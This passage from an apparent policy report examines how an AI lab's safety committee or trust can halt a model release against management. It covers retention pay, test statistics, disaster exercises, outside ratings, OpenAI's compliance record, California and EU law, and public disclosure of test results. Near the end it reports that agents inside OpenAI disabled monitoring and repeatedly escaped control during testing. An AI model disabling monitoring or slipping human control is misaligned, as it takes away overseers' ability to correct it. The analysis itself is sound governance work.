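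**Retention terms.** California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, so a lab there has to pay people to stay. Tidewell could promise each of its 25 checkers $2 million for staying 90 days after any override, a total of $50 million. It could also promise that a planned sale of employees' shares will go ahead during a halt, though the buyer would have to agree. Other employees may resent the bonuses, and people paid to stay can't show as clearly that they think the guardian is wrong.

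**Contracts that survive an override.** Loan and supply contracts can state that a halt isn't a default, that appointing new directors doesn't count as a change of control, and that a supplier must give 90 days' notice before suspending service. They can also pause revenue targets during a halt. Lenders and suppliers will charge for these terms. One extra percentage point of interest on Tidewell's $15 billion loan would cost $150 million a year. The terms are cheapest when several lenders are competing for the business, and a lab probably can't get them once a dispute has started.

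The guardian can draft messages in advance to staff, customers and investors that explain its power, how long the halt will last and what would end it. It can also find an interim chief executive who agrees beforehand to support the halt. The drafts take little work, but a leak could start the crisis they were written for. They also need blanks for the facts, because a false statement would damage the guardian's credibility and might lead to a lawsuit.

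### Whether pressure is a healthy check

Some people would consider these defences a mistake, because guardians can be wrong and one that can resist any amount of pressure is therefore dangerous. Employees often understand the technology better than a part-time committee does, so if nearly all of them object, they may have noticed something the committee missed. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its letter, writing that there was no reason to question the "integrity or genuineness" of its employees' support for Altman.

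The argument is sound if people push harder against bad overrides than good ones. To test this, the survey firm can ask half the key staff about a halt based on strong evidence and the other half about one based on weak evidence. Suppose the results suggest that staff would revolt against 60% of mistaken halts and 10% of justified ones. If a halt had a 50% chance of being mistaken before the staff reacted, a revolt would raise that chance to 86%, and the guardian would be foolish to ignore it. But if staff would also revolt against 50% of justified halts, a revolt would raise the chance only to 55%, and the guardian would learn very little from it.

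Pressure from investors and suppliers is probably closer to the second case. Their losses depend on how much money the model would have earned, and a dangerous model can earn as much as a safe one. Employees are more likely to know whether the danger is real, but the value of their shares also depends on the release.

A sensible compromise is to let strong opposition trigger a review of the evidence but not end the halt. The override then needs to last only as long as the review. If that takes 30 days, Tidewell has plenty of cash, and the main risk is that the 25 people who would do the review leave. Paying them to stay would cost far less than a larger reserve and would also help the lab find out sooner if the guardian was wrong.

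## What a passed test proves and who should see it

A lab's safety committee that has passed every test might still fail often, because a weak committee can pass a few tests in a row by luck. If a committee fails 45% of the time, its chance of passing five in a row is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. Statisticians commonly use 5% as the point below which luck is hard to believe. By that standard, five straight passes rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

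After *n* independent passes and no failures, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Passes in a row | Highest failure rate the tester can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

The limit is not an estimate of the committee's actual failure rate. A committee that has passed five tests may fail only 2% of the time, but five tests can't show that. At two full exercises a year, running 59 tests would take almost 30 years.

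Some steps of an override are much easier to repeat than others. Engineers could practise stopping harmless jobs 59 times in a few weeks, and ten sessions of six one-page decision games would give a committee 60 cases. But nobody can stage 59 realistic revolts by staff and investors. An override fails at least as often as its weakest step, so if a committee has faced realistic pressure only twice and held out both times, the upper limit on the whole override's failure rate is at least 78%.

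### Why real tests prove less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that each test is as hard as a real crisis. Suppose a tester thinks a committee is equally likely to be sound or weak. On a hard test, a sound committee passes 90% of the time and a weak one 40%. On an easy test, a sound committee passes 99% of the time and a weak one 90%.

| Test | Chance the committee is sound after a pass | After a failure |
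|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% | 14% |
| Easy | 52% | 9% |

The easy test gives strong evidence about the safeguards if they fail it, but almost none if they pass. In both rows, the tester learns more from one failure than from one pass. A failure also usually has a cause that somebody can fix, such as a missing signature, but the tester should first check that the planners didn't cause it with a confusing scenario.

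The formula also assumes that the committee's membership stays the same. If a trust holds two exercises a year and changes one member a year, the current group will never have more than two results. Older results are still useful for checking the contracts and phone numbers, which haven't changed, but discarding them is about right for the deciding step. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, its chair, Bret Taylor, said in the announcement that Christiano would strengthen the Safety and Security Committee's work. That seems likely, but the two delays that the committee's chair described in court in May happened before Christiano arrived, so they are weaker evidence of how the board would act now.

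People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. In 2015 US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Managers who know the date of a drill can similarly improve the result, without dishonesty, by putting their most reliable engineer on duty.

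### Four exercises and what happened next

In July 2004, roughly 300 officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that flooded New Orleans. In the scenario, more than a million people evacuated and about 60,000 died. The planners correctly expected water to pour over the levees and trap people without cars.

Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. Louisiana used some of the rescue and medical plans from the exercise. But the plan for moving stranded people was unfinished, and thousands waited days for buses at the Superdome and the convention centre. Senate investigators heard that a follow-up workshop had been put off because FEMA couldn't find about $15,000 for travel.

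In October 2016, about 950 people spent three days responding to an invented flu pandemic in Britain's Exercise Cygnus. The exercise's report concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared for a severe pandemic and that social care in particular would be unable to cope. By June 2020, a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, officials had completed work on eight of the report's 22 lessons, according to evidence at the public inquiry. One useful result was a draft emergency law that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Much of the other work had lost staff to planning for a possible no-deal Brexit.

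The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019, with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, a flu from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. A draft report in October 2019 found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country could not make enough masks and other protective equipment. The first US case of Covid-19 was confirmed three months later. Nobody could have built enough mask factories by then, but the government had time to decide who would lead. Instead, the White House changed the leadership of its response twice between January and March 2020.

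Both pandemic exercises were about flu, and Cygnus began in the seventh week of its simulated outbreak, so the players never had to decide whether to contain the virus with mass testing or a lockdown. Labs therefore have reason to start some exercise scenarios well before a release date and others after a model has escaped the lab's control.

The US military's Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise in the summer of 2002, went wrong in another way. It cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the US side couldn't intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

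The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on, with good reason, because thousands of troops were waiting to try out other things. They also restricted what Van Riper could do, and he gave up his command in protest. The military then announced that the exercise had validated its main ideas, although it later acknowledged in its own report that the organisers had scripted the ending. If a lab's exercise has to restart, the evaluators should record the first result as a failure and score the second run separately.

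The Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exercises all exposed weaknesses that later mattered, but nobody had enough money, staff or time to finish fixing them. These cases are famous partly because the disasters went badly, so they may give too gloomy a picture. Boston's emergency services had practised for a large attack before the 2013 marathon bombing, and every victim who reached a hospital alive survived. Luck also helped, because many medical staff were already at the finish line.

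### Whether exercises improve performance

The best controlled evidence comes from medicine, where emergencies are common enough to measure outcomes. In a trial published by Alexander Arriaga and colleagues in 2013, 17 operating-theatre teams went through 106 simulated crises. Teams with a written checklist missed 6% of the life-saving steps, compared with 23% for teams without one. A committee with a ready-made order on file might benefit in the same way, since it wouldn't have to remember what the order must contain.

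The evidence on real patients is mixed. A hospital in Bristol trained its maternity staff to deal with births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. The share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%, though other changes at the hospital may have contributed. A Dutch trial then randomly assigned 24 maternity units to a day of team training or no training. The trained units did no better on the main measure of complications, but fewer of their babies were hurt when a shoulder got stuck.

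Practice therefore seems to help most when there is a known series of actions to carry out. Drills should make a guardian faster at calling a meeting, signing an order and stopping a model, which are all actions of this kind. Standing up to a chief executive is different, and none of these trials measured anything like it. Studies of disaster exercises don't fill this gap, because they mostly measure whether participants feel better prepared.

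### What outside ratings measure

Outsiders have mostly rated labs by reading their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

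The median governance score was only 20%, but a company that copied its best competitors would have scored 75%. Companies could therefore improve a lot just by adopting arrangements that another lab has already written down. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that companies may not do what their documents promise. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk because it described such a post in detail. Under this method, a trust can also earn credit for existing, even if its members have never disagreed with management. A rating like this is a reasonable check of a safeguard's design, but investors and regulators shouldn't read it as evidence that the safeguard operates.

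Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, looks at conduct instead, comparing the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. She concludes that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests. This is closer to what a tester wants to know, but public conduct doesn't show what a guardian prevented in private. The two delays at OpenAI, for example, became public only because the committee's chair had to testify in somebody else's lawsuit.

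### OpenAI's compliance record

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware contain promises that outsiders can check. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of them.

| Mark | Promises |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Too early to say | 2 |

The biggest group is "presumed compliant", which mostly means the coalition saw no sign of a breach and couldn't look further. That group includes the committee's contractual right to approve safety decisions, which OpenAI has never published. The three possible breaches concern whether directors put the mission first on safety, whether the foundation has enough staff and resources, and whether most of the company's directors are really independent. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies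 that are significant OpenAI customers.

A mark also depends on the standard behind it. *Not For Private Gain* marks the foundation's control of the company as compliant, because the foundation still holds the shares that carry the power to appoint directors. *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, since nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The facts are the same in both, but readers who saw only one mark would get quite a different impression from readers who saw only the other.

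OpenAI also committed, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), to publish reports at least once a year that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The first was due by late October 2026. OpenAI hadn't published it by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since.

Even a report delivered on time might contain little about overrides. The company writes it, not the foundation, and a duty to demonstrate progress doesn't clearly include a duty to admit failures. Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the report. The first four are about the committee: which decisions count as safety and security, when the committee has used its powers, what resources it has, and how it learns of incidents. The coalition also wants to know whether the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing. A tester can use these questions unchanged.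 None of them covers whether anyone has tested the committee, so that should be a ninth topic.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, including the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one.

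The law also gives staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and requires the company to share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. This helps with the first step of an override, but the reports may not reach the right people. Anthropic's trustees aren't directors, so the law doesn't require anyone to show them the reports. The chair of OpenAI's committee isn't a director either, but he should receive the reports along with the board's other safety information.

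Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to make a board or another independent body responsible for overseeing the most serious risks, and to have someone check that their measures work. They send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

Neither set of rules requires a lab to rehearse an override or publish the result. Tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well these companies are governed because "they're not required to make very much public". Still, published commitments give outsiders something to enforce. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, an accusation the group could make only because the promise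 was public.

### Who should run the test and who should read it

The guardian should commission every test and have an outsider run it, as in a tabletop exercise. It can also hire an auditor to check that the test happened as described. Computer security auditors already offer a suitable model in their "Type 2" reports, which cover how a company's controls operated over several months. A lab's guardian needs this kind of report rather than a "Type 1" report, which covers how the controls are designed on a given date.

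Four outside groups now examine OpenAI's models from inside the company. According to OpenAI, they work under published protocols that cover conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and the publication of results. Similar rules could let an auditor examine the committee.

| Reader | What they need | What they can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardian | The full report | Order repairs and another test | Members may play down their own mistakes |
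| Management | The repairs it has to make | Make them | It learns where the guardian is weak |
| An outside auditor | The full report and the original logs | Confirm the result | Whoever pays may influence the auditor |
| An attorney general | The failures and any missed deadlines | Demand changes or go to court | The report could become evidence |
| The public | One page | Compare labs and years | Opponents can read it too |

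California's attorney general can ask for results at the regular meetings provided for in his agreement with OpenAI. Senior people from OpenAI's business must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, with an agenda set in advance. The agreement doesn't mention such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, so he would have to ask for its chair to attend. Nothing about what happens at these meetings is public. Anthropic's trust has no equivalent official to report to, so public disclosure is more important there.

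### A disclosure short enough to publish

A full report on an exercise may run to fifty pages and name people who made mistakes. The public version can fit on one page. Fennick AI, the fictional lab whose committee failed to stop the release of its Heron model in a tabletop exercise, might publish this:

| Item | Fennick's entry |
|---|---|
| What we tested | Whether the safety committee could stop a release within 72 hours against management's wishes |
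| How, and with whom | A tabletop exercise in February with all five current members |
| Who ran it | An outside facilitator and two evaluators, whom the committee chose and paid |
| Steps passed | Learning of the problem, deciding, outlasting the pressure |
| Steps failed | Legal force: the first order was only a recommendation. Being carried out: a supplier wouldn't take the committee's instructions |
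| Repairs | New template for orders: finished 1 March. Supplier contract: due 31 March, finished 20 April |
| Other tests this year | One, in which the committee correctly decided not to intervene |
| What we didn't test | Real resignations, or real pressure from investors |

A late repair stays in the published record. After the Pam and Cygnus exercises, a public list of missed deadlines might have done more good than another one.

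The row for other tests prevents a lab from running several tests and publishing only the best result. If a committee has an even chance of passing each test, it has a 97% chance of passing at least one of five. The guardian should also announce each test in advance and promise to publish the result. For surprise drills, the guardian can announce how many will take place that year without giving dates.

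The page has no overall grade. "Our oversight passed" would be the line that everybody quoted, and one pass can't support it.

### What candour costs

Like a list of legal weaknesses, such a page could show opponents where to attack. The most likely opponent is the lab's own management, which has to know about the weaknesses to repair them, so publication mainly informs investors, suppliers and rivals. A short delay deals with most of that risk. Google's security researchers typically give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A guardian could similarly publish a failure once the lab has repaired it or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

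Secrecy also does harm. The British government published the Cygnus report only in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it, and the Crimson Contagion draft reached the public through the press in March 2020. Voters and legislators therefore couldn't press for repairs while there was still time. Publishing results doesn't guarantee repairs, though. FEMA announced Pam's alarming results within days, but much of the work was still unfinished a year later.

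Legal risk is a more serious reason for silence. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that the disclosure helped the state's case.

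Bonta's lawsuit also draws on OpenAI's alleged withholding of information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI told Boone that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major lab has found.

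The lawsuit puts the foundation in an awkward position, because it is now a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to oversee. Its lawyers may advise against writing down any criticism of the safety committee. The official best placed to demand a test of the committee could also use a bad result in court.

Heavier penalties could make this worse. Not For Private Gain describes how OpenAI wrote a second, weaker safety framework to comply with California and EU law, while keeping its older policy in place. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, but the newer one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". If a state fined labs for failing governance tests, labs would probably choose easier tests. Fining them for hiding a result, lying about one or missing a repair deadline would be better.

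Aviation offers a way to reduce the legal risk. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. An attorney general could agree not to use a governance test as evidence if the lab published the result and finished the repairs on time. The promise would have to cover only what the test revealed. Otherwise, a lab could run a test on a danger it already knew about and claim protection for having ignored it.
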